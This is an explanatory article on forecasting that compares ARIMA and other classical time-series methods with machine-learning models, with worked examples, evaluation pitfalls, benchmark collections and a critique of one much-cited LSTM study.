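# Machine-Learning Forecasters Compared with ARIMA and Classical Models on Time Series

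## What are ARIMA and its machine-learning rivals, and how does each make a forecast?

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Shops use it to forecast next month's sales, and grid operators use it to forecast tomorrow's demand for power. The older methods, which come from statistics, include exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s, and ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which became the standard linear model after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published their textbook on it in 1970. Machine-learning methods use a general-purpose algorithm to fit a flexible function to examples. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, date the first neural-network forecasts to 1964, with little follow-up until backpropagation, the usual way of training such networks, appeared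 almost twenty years later. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested both families on collections of real series to see which forecasts better.

### The parts of a series

A time series is a list of observations in time order, normally at equal intervals. Take an invented shop with these monthly sales, in thousands of dollars, from one December to the next:

| Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
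|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 96 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 112 | 108 | 107 | 109 | 113 | 118 | 130 |

The task is to forecast the coming January.

Freie Universität Berlin's *Seasonal decompositon* divides such a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a residual. The trend is the long-term rise or fall, here a gain of roughly 0.7 a month. The seasonal pattern, such as the jump every December and the slump after it, repeats with a fixed and known period $m$, which is 12 for monthly data. The residual is the noise left over. In the additive form the three parts sum to the observation, so the latest December might be 112 (trend) + 17 (season) + 1 (residual) = 130. In the multiplicative form they are multiplied, here roughly 112 × 1.15 × 1.01, which suits a series whose seasonal swings grow with its level.

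Estimating the seasonal pattern takes several years of data. Classical decomposition divides each month's value by an average of the twelve months around it, then averages those ratios for each calendar month. Suppose the shop's earlier records give average ratios of 1.15 for December and 0.95 for January. The forecaster divides every value by its month's ratio to deseasonalise the series, then multiplies the forecast by the ratio for the month ahead, which is 0.95 if that month is January.

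### Naive rules

The naive forecast repeats the last value, which gives 130 for January. That is a poor guess for a shop with a Christmas peak. Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m}$$

for horizons $h$ of up to one cycle. The forecast for January is last January's 100. This looks too crude to be worth testing, but *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an open textbook on demand forecasting, gives a condition under which it is the best forecast possible: each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. What it misses in the shop's case is the growth since last January.

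Naive 2 reflects that growth because it carries the last deseasonalised value forward and then restores the seasonal pattern. Here, 130 / 1.15 is about 113, and 113 × 0.95 is about 107. Makridakis and colleagues use the name in this sense, but *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) uses "Naive2" for the seasonal naive rule.

### Autoregression, differencing and ARIMA

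An autoregressive model forecasts a series as a weighted sum of its own recent values. With $p$ of them, the AR($p$) model is

$$y_t = c + w_1\,y_{t-1} + w_2\,y_{t-2} + \dots + w_p\,y_{t-p} + e_t$$

where $c$ is a constant, the $w$'s are weights estimated from the history, and $e_t$ is the error, the part of the new value that the past does not account for. Earlier values used as inputs are lags: $y_{t-1}$ is lag 1 and $y_{t-12}$ is lag 12. An AR(1) model with $c = 22$ and $w_1 = 0.8$ would forecast 22 + 0.8 × 130 = 126 for the shop's January. That is far too high, because nothing in the equation refers to the time of year.

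A moving-average model, MA($q$), uses the last $q$ forecast errors as inputs instead of past values. If December's sales were 8 above the forecast and the weight on the last error is 0.5, the model adds 4 to its forecast for January. Because these errors can't be observed directly, the software reconstructs them by running the model through the history and comparing each one-step forecast with the actual value.

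Both models assume a stationary series, which Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026) define in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* as one with a constant mean, a constant and finite variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on how far apart in time they are. A series with a trend is not stationary. The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous value, so the shop's last entry becomes 130 − 118 = 12. Seasonal differencing instead takes the change from the same month a year earlier, 130 − 120 = 10, which removes both a stable seasonal pattern and steady growth.

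ARIMA($p,d,q$) differences the series $d$ times, models the result with $p$ past values and $q$ past errors, then undoes the differencing to get back to sales. The seasonal form, ARIMA($p,d,q$)($P,D,Q$)$_m$, adds $D$ seasonal differences, and $P$ values and $Q$ errors from whole seasonal cycles back. Penn State's course notes *Seasonal Models* use monthly sales of cooling fans to explain why both the seasonal and non-seasonal terms are useful, since last month's sales and those of the same month a year ago can each help predict this month's.

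A small seasonal model shows the arithmetic. Take one seasonal difference, then forecast that difference as 0.6 times its latest value. For the next month this comes to

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_{t-11} + 0.6\,(y_t - y_{t-12})$$

The forecast is the value 12 months before the target month, plus 0.6 times the amount by which the latest value exceeds the one 12 months before it. Last January was 100, the latest December 130 and the previous December 120, so the January forecast is 100 + 0.6 × (130 − 120) = 106. Last February was 96, and the January forecast stands in for the actual January value, so the February forecast is 96 + 0.6 × (106 − 100) = 99.6. The gain over the previous year shrinks from 10 in December to 6 in January and 3.6 in February, and later forecasts move closer still to last year's values.

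In the notation above, this is ARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,0)$_{12}$. If the weight were 0, the forecast would be 100, the same as the seasonal naive forecast. R Documentation's *rwf* manual page lists seasonal naive as ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_m$ and the plain naive rule as ARIMA(0,1,0). Both rules are special cases of ARIMA, so a well-chosen ARIMA model should seldom do much worse than either, although estimation error on a short series can make it do so.

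### Exponential smoothing, Theta and averages

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of a series and moves it part of the way towards each new value. Tjøstheim (2025), in *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, writes it as

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147, and so on down. Holt's method adds a slope for series with a trend. The damped version shrinks that slope at every step ahead, so that a long forecast flattens out instead of climbing for ever. Holt-Winters adds a seasonal term for each month.

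ETS (error, trend and seasonality) is the statistical framework that covers all of these. In its fully additive version, the forecast is the sum of the level, the slope and a seasonal term, and after each observation the model corrects each part by a fraction of the error. Suppose that before December the shop's level was 111, its slope 0.7 and December's seasonal term 17. The forecast was 128.7 and sales were 130, an error of 1.3. If the model adds 30% of the error to the level and 10% to the slope, the new level is 111 + 0.7 + 0.39 = 112.09 and the new slope is 0.7 + 0.13 = 0.83. With a January term of −5.5, the next forecast is about 107.4.

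Theta starts from deseasonalised data. In its original form, it fits a straight trend line and builds a second series whose values lie twice as far from the line as the data do. It extends the line, forecasts the second series with simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed in 2003 that the result equals simple exponential smoothing with a drift of half the trend line's slope. Theta won the M3 competition, which tested methods on 3,003 series, and has been a standard benchmark since the results were published in 2000.

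Forecasters also average the output of several methods. The four January forecasts that allow for the season (100 from seasonal naive, about 107 from Naive 2, 106 from the seasonal autoregression and about 107 from ETS) have a mean of 105. *Averages of Forecasts* (1983) found that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made the choice of methods matter less. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, say the main reason for averaging is that it reduces the risk of relying on a single "best" method that turns out to be the wrong one. The gain in accuracy is usually modest. Makridakis and colleagues averaged simple, Holt and damped smoothing into a benchmark called Comb. On 1,045 monthly series, its mean percentage error over an 18-month horizon was 10.97, against 11.26, 11.51 and 11.02 for the three methods on their own.

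### How software chooses the model

ARIMA once had a reputation as a craft because analysts had to pick $p$, $d$ and $q$ by studying plots of the correlations between lags. Comparisons on thousands of series need an automatic procedure. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes the best-known one, which is part of the *forecast* package for R.

The ARIMA routine first uses unit-root tests to decide how many times to difference the series. A series with a unit root has no fixed level to return to, because every shock shifts it permanently, and differencing removes the unit root. The routine applies the KPSS test, which assumes there is no unit root. If the test rejects that assumption, the routine differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer a test that starts from this assumption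 because it leads to fewer differences, and unnecessary differencing harms forecasts. For the seasonal difference, the 2008 version used a separate test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. According to Hyndman's manual page for *auto.arima*, the default now depends on an estimate of how strong the seasonality is.

With the differencing fixed, the routine compares models by an information criterion, normally Akaike's (AIC):

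$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the history, and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters. A lower AIC is better, so an extra lag must improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for another parameter. The AIC cannot be used to choose the number of differences, because differencing changes the data and makes the likelihoods incomparable. Even with $p$ and $q$ capped at 3 and $P$ and $Q$ at 1, there are 64 combinations of orders to try. Instead of fitting them all, the routine fits a few simple models, keeps the best, tries neighbours with slightly different orders, and stops when none has a lower AIC. Hyndman's manual page recommends switching this shortcut off for anyone with a single series and time to spare, so the "automatic ARIMA" in a large comparison is often a fast version of the method.

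ETS needs no unit-root test. Its 15 pairings of trend and seasonal type can each have additive or multiplicative errors, which makes 30 models. The software fits those that suit the data and keeps the one with the lowest AIC.

ETS (exponential smoothing) and ARIMA are overlapping families of models. Hyndman and Khandakar call it a myth that ETS is a special case of ARIMA. The linear smoothing models have exact ARIMA equivalents, but those with multiplicative parts have none, and many ARIMA models have no smoothing counterpart. Having more models to choose from does not necessarily improve forecasts. In 2002 tests on the M3 data, exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on the seasonal series and lost to it on the annual ones. Hyndman guessed that ARIMA did worse on seasonal data because its many seasonal models leave more room to pick the wrong one.

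### Forecasting as regression

Machine-learning methods mostly know nothing about time. A random forest or a basic neural network expects a table in which each row holds some inputs and a target, and it fits a function from the one to the other. To forecast with it, the analyst cuts the series into such rows. The inputs are the last $p$ values, also called the input window, and the target is the value that came next. With $p = 3$, the first three rows from the shop's sales are:

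| Target month | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 120 | 100 | 96 | 104 |
| April | 100 | 96 | 104 | 106 |
| May | 96 | 104 | 106 | 110 |

Thirteen months of data yield ten rows. To forecast January, the analyst gives the model the latest three values (113, 118, 130), and the output is the forecast. As Cerqueira and colleagues put it, this is now a multiple regression problem, and any regression algorithm can be used.

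The choice of $p$ matters because it determines which past values the model can use. With three lags, the row for January does not contain last January's sales, which the seasonal model above used for its forecast. To capture seasonality, the analyst can widen the window to 12 or more lags, deseasonalise the series first, or add columns such as the month of the year. Other columns can hold covariates, which are inputs other than the series' own past, such as prices or holidays. A version of ARIMA called ARIMAX can also take covariates.

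A model trained on a table with one target column forecasts one step ahead. Pagliaro and Anzalone describe three ways to forecast further ahead. The recursive strategy uses each forecast as an input for the next, as the hand-worked model did for February, so errors can build up. The direct strategy trains a separate model for every horizon. A multi-output model predicts all the future values at once, an approach that has become usual for deep neural networks.

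### The learners

A multilayer perceptron is the basic neural network. Each unit in its hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curved function, and the output is a weighted sum of those results. Without the curved function, the network is a linear autoregression, which is why Makridakis and colleagues call ARIMA the linear form of the perceptron. The comparison is loose because ARIMA can also use past errors, which the lag table doesn't include. The network's added flexibility requires more parameters. Their networks had up to five inputs, and those with five had eleven hidden units. A network of that size has 78 weights to estimate from a series of roughly a hundred months, while an AR(5) model has six coefficients.

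A recurrent network reads the values one at a time and carries a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step from the new value and the previous state. In practice, the influence of distant values tends to fade. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps, discards and outputs, so information can last over many more steps. A convolutional network slides small filters along the series, each responding to a particular local shape. It stacks layers of these filters to cover longer stretches.

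A regression tree splits the rows into groups by a sequence of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether lag 1 is above 105. Its forecast for a new row is the average target of the group that row falls into. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows with a random choice of inputs at each split. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations of gradient boosting.

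Nearest neighbours does no fitting in advance. It finds the $K$ past rows most similar to the current one and averages their targets. If the three rows above were the whole table and $K$ were 2, the May and April rows would be closest to (113, 118, 130), and the forecast would be (110 + 106) / 2 = 108. Like trees and forests, nearest neighbours can never forecast a value above the largest past target, because its forecast is an average of past targets.

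### One model per series, or one for all

Ten years of monthly data contain 120 values. If each row uses the previous 12 values (lags) as inputs, the table has 108 rows, which is very little data for a flexible machine-learning model. A company with a thousand products, however, has a thousand such tables and can stack them into one training set.

*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) calls a method local if it estimates parameters separately for each series, and global if it estimates one set jointly from all the series. With 12 lags and a constant, a thousand local autoregressions have 13,000 coefficients in total, while a single global one has 13. The global model still forecasts each series from its own past, unlike a multivariate model, which describes how the series move together. ARIMA and ETS are usually local. A neural network can be trained either way without changing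 its design, so its performance on a dataset is hard to interpret without knowing which way it was trained.

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that global and local methods are equally general, so one function shared across a varied collection of series can produce any set of forecasts that separate models could. The shared function may have to be more complex to do this, but it is fitted to far more data, which can support the added complexity. The advantage of pooling does not depend on neural networks. In the paper's experiments, global linear models matched or beat the best local methods with orders of magnitude fewer parameters, though deep networks did better still.

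Those global linear models make it hard to separate "statistical" from "machine-learning" forecasting. An AR($p$) model is a textbook statistical method, but it is also the result of running linear regression on the lag table. Cerqueira and colleagues call the split "often a bit artificial" and keep it for consistency with earlier work; their own machine-learning group includes a penalised linear regression on ten lags. Makridakis and colleagues distinguish the two groups by whether their algorithms are linear or non-linear, but ETS models with multiplicative components are non-linear and are still classed as statistical. In practice, a method's label depends on which research community developed it. The length of the input window, the treatment of seasonality and the choice between local and global training can each affect a result as much as the choice between a "statistical" and a "machine-learning"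 method.

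## How is a fair comparison of forecasters run?

The basic way to test a forecasting method is to hide the end of a series, forecast it from the rest, and measure how far the forecasts fall from the hidden values. A comparison runs the same test on every method, using the same series. The experimenter must also choose how far ahead to forecast, how many dates to forecast from, which error measure to use, and which baselines to include. These choices can change which method performs best.

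### Holding out the end of the series

Suppose the invented shop has ten years of monthly sales, or 120 values. The simplest design, which has a fixed origin, is to fit each method to the first 102 months and forecast the last 18 all at once. Forecasting competitions mostly work this way, because the organisers can keep the outcomes secret until the entries are in. But each method then makes only one forecast per series at each horizon, and the result may depend heavily on what happened in those 18 months.

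The forecast horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast. A shop that orders stock three months ahead needs to know the error at three months. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) warns that averaging errors over a long horizon mixes very different problems. The last few values may matter most for predicting the next step, while only trend and seasonality may matter 400 steps ahead, so different methods can do well at each horizon.

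A rolling-origin test repeats the exercise from many dates. The analyst fits the methods to months 1 to 84 and forecasts months 85 to 87, then adds month 85 to the history and forecasts months 86 to 88, and so on to the end of the data. That gives 34 forecasts at each of the three horizons. The history can keep growing or drop its oldest month each time a new one is added. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 origins for a dataset with fewer than ten series and one for a dataset with more than 2,000, partly to limit computation.

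Analysts usually refit ARIMA and ETS at every origin, but they often train a machine-learning model once and then only give it the new values as inputs, so by the later origins its parameters rest on older data than ARIMA's do. Settings such as the number of lags also need to be chosen on a separate held-out stretch, because choosing them by test error uses the values being forecast. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for pretrained models, reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing and tunes neural networks on the last window before it.

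### How shuffling leaks the future

K-fold cross-validation, the standard test elsewhere in machine learning, can understate the error of real forecasts. It shuffles the rows, splits them into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been the test part once. In the shop's lag table, the March row may land in the test part and the April row in the training part. The training data then contain March's sales (as lag 1 in the April row) and April's sales (as the target). On a series with a trend, the model only has to fill gaps between known values, which is easier than continuing past the end of the series.

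Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in 2018, however, that shuffled cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model on a stationary series, provided the model's errors are uncorrelated. Hewamalage and colleagues cite this result and recommend the method for short series, where a rolling origin would leave too little training data. For series with trends or shifts in level, which most real series have, they prefer tests that respect time order.

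Information can leak from the test period even when the rows are kept in order. If an analyst deseasonalises or smooths the whole series before splitting it, the training data will contain information from the test period. A "one-day-ahead" model that uses a full day's average can't run until midnight, which may be too late for anyone to act on the forecast. Global models can also leak in collections such as M3 and M4, where the series end at different dates, because the training data from one series may show a recession that falls in another's test period. A pretrained model may even have been trained on the test series themselves.

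### Forecasting several steps ahead

Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, set out the drawbacks of the recursive, direct and multi-output strategies. With a one-step model $f$, the recursive forecast for two steps ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+2} = f(\hat y_{t+1},\, y_t,\, \dots,\, y_{t-p+2})$$

With 12 lags and an 18-month horizon, from the thirteenth step onwards every input is a forecast with its own error. In 2024, Aksu and colleagues blamed the resulting build-up of errors for the decline in performance of two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, at medium and long horizons.

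In the direct strategy, the model for horizon $h$ uses only observed values:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = f_h(y_t,\, \dots,\, y_{t-p+1})$$

No forecast is an input to another, but an 18-month horizon requires 18 models. Because these models are fitted separately, their forecasts can form a jagged path even when the best forecast is a smooth trend.

A multi-output model returns the whole path at once:

$$(\hat y_{t+1},\, \dots,\, \hat y_{t+H}) = F(y_t,\, \dots,\, y_{t-p+1})$$

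Forecasting all horizons with one multi-output model avoids the build-up of errors and lets the forecasts depend on one another. It is also less flexible, because all horizons share one model structure. A nearest-neighbours model, for instance, must use the same number of neighbours to forecast one month ahead and eighteen months ahead. A compromise is to split the horizon into blocks and use a separate multi-output model for each.

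Earlier studies disagreed about whether recursive or direct forecasts were better. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared strategies using the same learner, a form of nearest neighbours, on the 111 series of the NN5 competition. Multi-output strategies performed best. The comparison covered only one learner and one kind of data, but it shows that the strategy can affect a result even when the algorithm stays the same. An ARIMA model normally forecasts recursively, so when a multi-output network beats it at long horizons, part of the gain may come from the strategy.

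### Three measures of error

Raw errors depend on units, so a comparison across series needs a scale-free measure. Let $T$ be the last month of training data and $H$ the horizon. The symmetric percentage error is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{200\,|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}$$

Despite its name, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) gives a larger error to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high by the same amount. If sales are 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 150 has an error of 40%. When sales are zero, any forecast other than zero has the maximum error of 200%, however close it is.

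MASE and RMSSE divide by the error of a naive rule on the training data instead. Let $e_h$ be the forecast error at step $h$, and let $d_t = y_t - y_{t-m}$ be the error that the naive rule would have made at time $t$ in the training data. Then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{(|e_1| + \dots + |e_H|)\,/\,H}{(|d_{m+1}| + \dots + |d_T|)\,/\,(T-m)}$$

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(e_1^2 + \dots + e_H^2)\,/\,H}{(d_{m+1}^2 + \dots + d_T^2)\,/\,(T-m)}}$$

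With $m$ equal to the seasonal period, the rule is seasonal naive. With $m = 1$, it is the plain naive rule. An invented ice-cream stand with quarterly sales shows the arithmetic:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, training | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Year 2, training | 24 | 56 | 84 | 32 |
| Year 3, forecast | 26 | 58 | 86 | 34 |
| Year 3, outcome | 27 | 60 | 90 | 33 |

The forecast errors are 1, 2, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2. In the training data, the changes from the same quarter a year earlier are 4, 6, 4 and 2, with a mean of 4. The MASE is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The same forecasts have an RMSSE of 0.55 and an sMAPE of 3.7%.

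A MASE below 1 doesn't always mean that a forecaster beat seasonal naive over the test period, because the denominator comes from the training period. Seasonal naive itself would have missed year 3 by 3.5 on average, for a MASE of 0.875. The choice of $m$ matters even more. With $m = 1$, the denominator is the average change between neighbouring quarters, about 32.6, and the MASE for the same forecasts falls from 0.5 to 0.06.

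Short histories also make the denominator unreliable. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compared a pretrained model with classical methods on simulated series. For one seasonal ARIMA process, the denominator's standard deviation was 33% of its mean with 24 months of history and 9% with 200 months. Dividing one method's error by another's on the same series mostly removes this problem, because both errors have the same denominator.

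### How the measure can change the winner

The constant forecast with the lowest absolute error is the median of the outcomes, and the one with the lowest squared error is their mean. For symmetric data the two coincide. For a product that sells 10 units one day in five and nothing on the other four days, the median is 0 and the mean is 2:

| Daily forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
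|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

When a product has no sales in most periods, a forecast of zero scores best on absolute error and therefore on MASE, but a shop that followed it would never stock the product. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend squared-error measures such as RMSSE for sparse demand. The M5 competition, which used daily sales of individual Walmart products, scored its entries with a weighted RMSSE.

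Shchur and colleagues found that the ranking of two models on real data depended on the accuracy measure. They scored TFT, a neural network trained separately for each task, and CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, by how often each beat another randomly chosen model. On a measure of the whole predicted range of outcomes, TFT won 51% of the time and CatBoost 34%. On MASE, which measures only the error of a single forecast for each date, CatBoost won 52% and TFT 46%.

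The choice of measure matters less when methods differ widely in accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that, on large samples, many different measures agreed on the best methods. Still, whoever makes the forecasts needs to know how the user will score them, so *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) urges users to disclose their measure.

### Baselines, averages and chance

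On a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best possible, and a method that beats it in a test does so by luck. Share prices are close to a random walk. For seasonal data, the minimum baseline is seasonal naive. Beating either baseline is weak evidence for a neural network, so a serious comparison also includes automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta. Ebrahim and El-Kotory add the average of these three, because the strongest classical entries in competitions have been combinations.

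The methods should also have the same information. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a pretrained model, reports that 68 of the 100 fev-bench tasks have covariates or several target series. On the 30 tasks with covariates whose future values are known in advance, the model's error was 36.7% below seasonal naive's without the covariates and 43.0% below with them. An ARIMA model that sees only the series' own past would do somewhat worse on such tasks because it has less information.

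A plain mean of raw errors across series mostly reflects the series with the largest values. Shchur and colleagues instead divide each model's error on a task by that of seasonal naive, take the geometric mean of the ratios over all tasks, and subtract it from 1. The resulting "skill score" measures how much a model reduces error on average relative to seasonal naive. They also report the win rate, which ignores the size of each win. The two measures can rank models differently. On MASE, an ensemble of classical methods had a higher win rate than TFT (48% against 46%) but a lower skill score (16% against 21%).

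The result also depends on whether scores are averaged over series or over datasets. About 100,000 of the roughly 144,000 series in GIFT-Eval are economic or financial, but they make up only six of the 55 datasets that Shchur and colleagues count in it. An average over series would mostly reflect performance on economic and financial data, which is one reason to average over datasets.

One model can still lead another by chance. To check for this, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from their set of 100, allowing repeats, and recompute each pairwise comparison. They do this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results all favour one model, its lead does not depend on a few tasks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods' errors on the same series, and correct for running 108 such tests against each rival. The traditional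 choice for comparing two forecasts of a single series is the Diebold-Mariano test, which allows for errors that correlate over time. Ebrahim and El-Kotory had planned to use it on real data but dropped it because three origins per series gave it too little power. With thousands of series, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters as well.

### The main collections

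Most of the published comparisons between machine learning and ARIMA use one or more of these:

| Collection | Series | Horizon (steps) | Main measure | Classical baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly | 6 to 18 | sMAPE | Naive 2, smoothing, Theta, ARIMA |
| NN3 (2007) | 111 monthly business series | 18 | sMAPE | Naive rules, smoothing, Theta, ARIMA |
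| NN5 (2008) | 111 daily series of cash-machine withdrawals | 56 | sMAPE | Naive rules, statistical entries |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000, yearly to hourly | 6 to 48 | sMAPE and MASE, relative to Naive 2 | Naive rules, smoothing, Theta, ETS, ARIMA |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 daily Walmart sales series, including totals | 28 | Weighted RMSSE | Naive rules, smoothing, ARIMA |
| Monash archive (2021) | 42 datasets in fev-bench's count, many fields | Varies, mostly short | MASE, among others | Smoothing, Theta, ETS, ARIMA |
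| Electricity-transformer and traffic sets | Readings from 2 transformers; 862 road sensors | 96 to 720 | Squared and absolute error on rescaled data | Vary by paper, often none |
| GIFT-Eval (2024) | About 144,000 in 23 datasets | 6 to 900 | Percentage error and a score for the whole predicted distribution, relative to seasonal naive | Naive rules, Theta, ETS, ARIMA |
| fev-bench (2025) | 100 tasks from 96 datasets | Set by task, such as 168 hours or 30 days | MASE and a score for predicted quantiles, relative to seasonal naive | Naive rules, Theta, ETS, ARIMA, an ensemble |

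The transformer and traffic datasets belong to a group of nine that became the usual test for long-horizon neural networks. Running each dataset at four horizons makes 36 tasks, but these are far from independent. Shchur and colleagues note that critics have faulted the group for having too many similar datasets and unrealistic test designs.

### Mistakes that recur

Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers at leading AI conferences, including some prize-winning ones, for using misleading baselines, such as non-seasonal models for long forecasts of seasonal series. Other papers compute percentage errors on values between −1 and 1, where dividing by an outcome near zero can give a good forecast a very large error. A subtler fault is training the new method on absolute error and the competing methods on squared error, then ranking them all by absolute error.

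They also object to the claim that ARIMA can handle non-stationary series and machine learning cannot. ARIMA handles such series by differencing the data, and an analyst can do the same before training any other model. Without that step, many machine-learning models forecast poorly outside the range of their training data, so the comparison partly measures how the data was prepared.

Plots can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. A one-step naive forecast of a random walk is the series shifted by one step, so on a chart it seems to follow the outcomes closely. Viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. A naive forecast of the same series many steps ahead is a flat line, which looks like the output of a broken model even though it is the best available forecast.

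Choosing examples after seeing the results causes a related error. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* points out that even a good forecast will look biased on the best- and worst-selling products. Most products that sold unusually well sold more than anyone could have expected, so their forecasts look too low.

### Checking one much-cited result

*Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series* (Siami Namin and Siami Namin, 2018) concluded that an LSTM network made errors 84 to 87% smaller than ARIMA's. The study used 12 series: six stock-market indices, with the Dow Jones counted twice (monthly and weekly), and six monthly US economic series, such as housing prices and the money stock. The models were trained on the first 70% of each series and forecast the rest one step at a time from a rolling origin, which is a sound design. However, 12 series is a small sample, and stock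 indices tend to move together, so the six financial results are not independent.

The 84% figure, for the economic series, is an artefact of averaging. It compares ARIMA's mean RMSE (root mean squared error) of 5.999 with the LSTM's 0.936. The paper itself says that RMSE is not for comparisons between datasets, and the money stock, measured in billions of dollars, supplies 84% of ARIMA's total. Series by series, the reductions were:

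| Economic series | ARIMA RMSE | LSTM RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care prices | 0.810 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Food and beverage prices | 0.478 | 0.397 | 17% |
| Housing prices | 0.522 | 0.430 | 18% |
| Transport prices | 2.672 | 0.569 | 79% |
| Dollar exchange rate | 1.286 | 0.251 | 80% |
| Money stock | 30.231 | 3.170 | 90% |

The mean of the six reductions is 47%. The 87% figure for the financial data does not have this problem, because the LSTM's error was 84 to 89% lower on every index.

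The ARIMA baseline was weak because every series got the same ARIMA(5,1,0) model, with five lags, one difference and no seasonal terms. The paper acknowledges that this "may not be the optimal model", and software that chooses the order automatically had been available for a decade. A better order could have narrowed the gap in accuracy on the economic series. It would hardly have helped on the stock indices, which are so close to random walks that no ARIMA model can do much better than the naive forecast.

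That makes the financial results the hardest to believe. For the S&P 500, the reported RMSE was 55.3 points for ARIMA and 7.8 for the LSTM. The index ranged from roughly 700 to 2,900 during the test years, so the LSTM's typical error would have been about 1% or less when forecasting a month ahead from past prices alone. Trading on forecasts that accurate would be very profitable.

One possible explanation for the LSTM's low error is that test data leaked into its input. In the printed algorithm, the network's input for each test forecast is the value used to score that forecast. The listing omits some steps, including the transformation of the data, so the mistake may be only in the listing. In the paper's experiments, accuracy also did not improve between 1 and 100 passes through the training data, which is odd for a network learning a difficult pattern but would make sense if the input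 contained the answer. The paper includes no naive forecast. If it had included one with an error near ARIMA's 55 points, the LSTM's error of 7.8 would have been a reason to check the code.

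## How did machine learning trained on one series at a time do against ARIMA?

Until the late 2010s, most machine-learning forecasters were local models, meaning each was trained on a single series, often with only about ten years of monthly values. On large collections of short business series, these models mostly did worse than ARIMA or about as well. The main explanation is that a flexible model needs more data than a short series contains, but the best-known comparison also put the machine-learning models at a disadvantage in other ways.

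### Neural networks in the early competitions

Some early studies favoured neural networks. *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* (Hill, O'Connor and Remus, 1996) compared networks with six statistical methods on series from the first M competition. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, the networks were significantly better. Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues reviewed this and similar studies in *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2010). They called the results "somewhat mixed" but added that networks had tended to outperform linear methods. Makridakis and colleagues quoted that sentence in 2018 without its second part.

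In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield were more cautious and advised against using networks as a black box. They fitted many networks to one well-known series of airline passenger numbers and compared the forecasts with those of ARIMA and Holt-Winters smoothing. The training routine could fail to converge or could settle on a poor solution, and a network that fitted the history well could still forecast badly.

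The M3 competition was a larger test, and its organisers particularly wanted neural-network researchers to take part, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. The neural-network entry that Makridakis and colleagues list is an automated one, which Balkin and Ord describe in *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000). Its error (sMAPE) over all 3,003 series was 14.1%, against 14.0% for ARIMA, 13.0% for Theta and 15.5% for Naive 2. The network was slightly more accurate than ARIMA over the first four steps (11.2% against 11.4%), but not at longer horizons.

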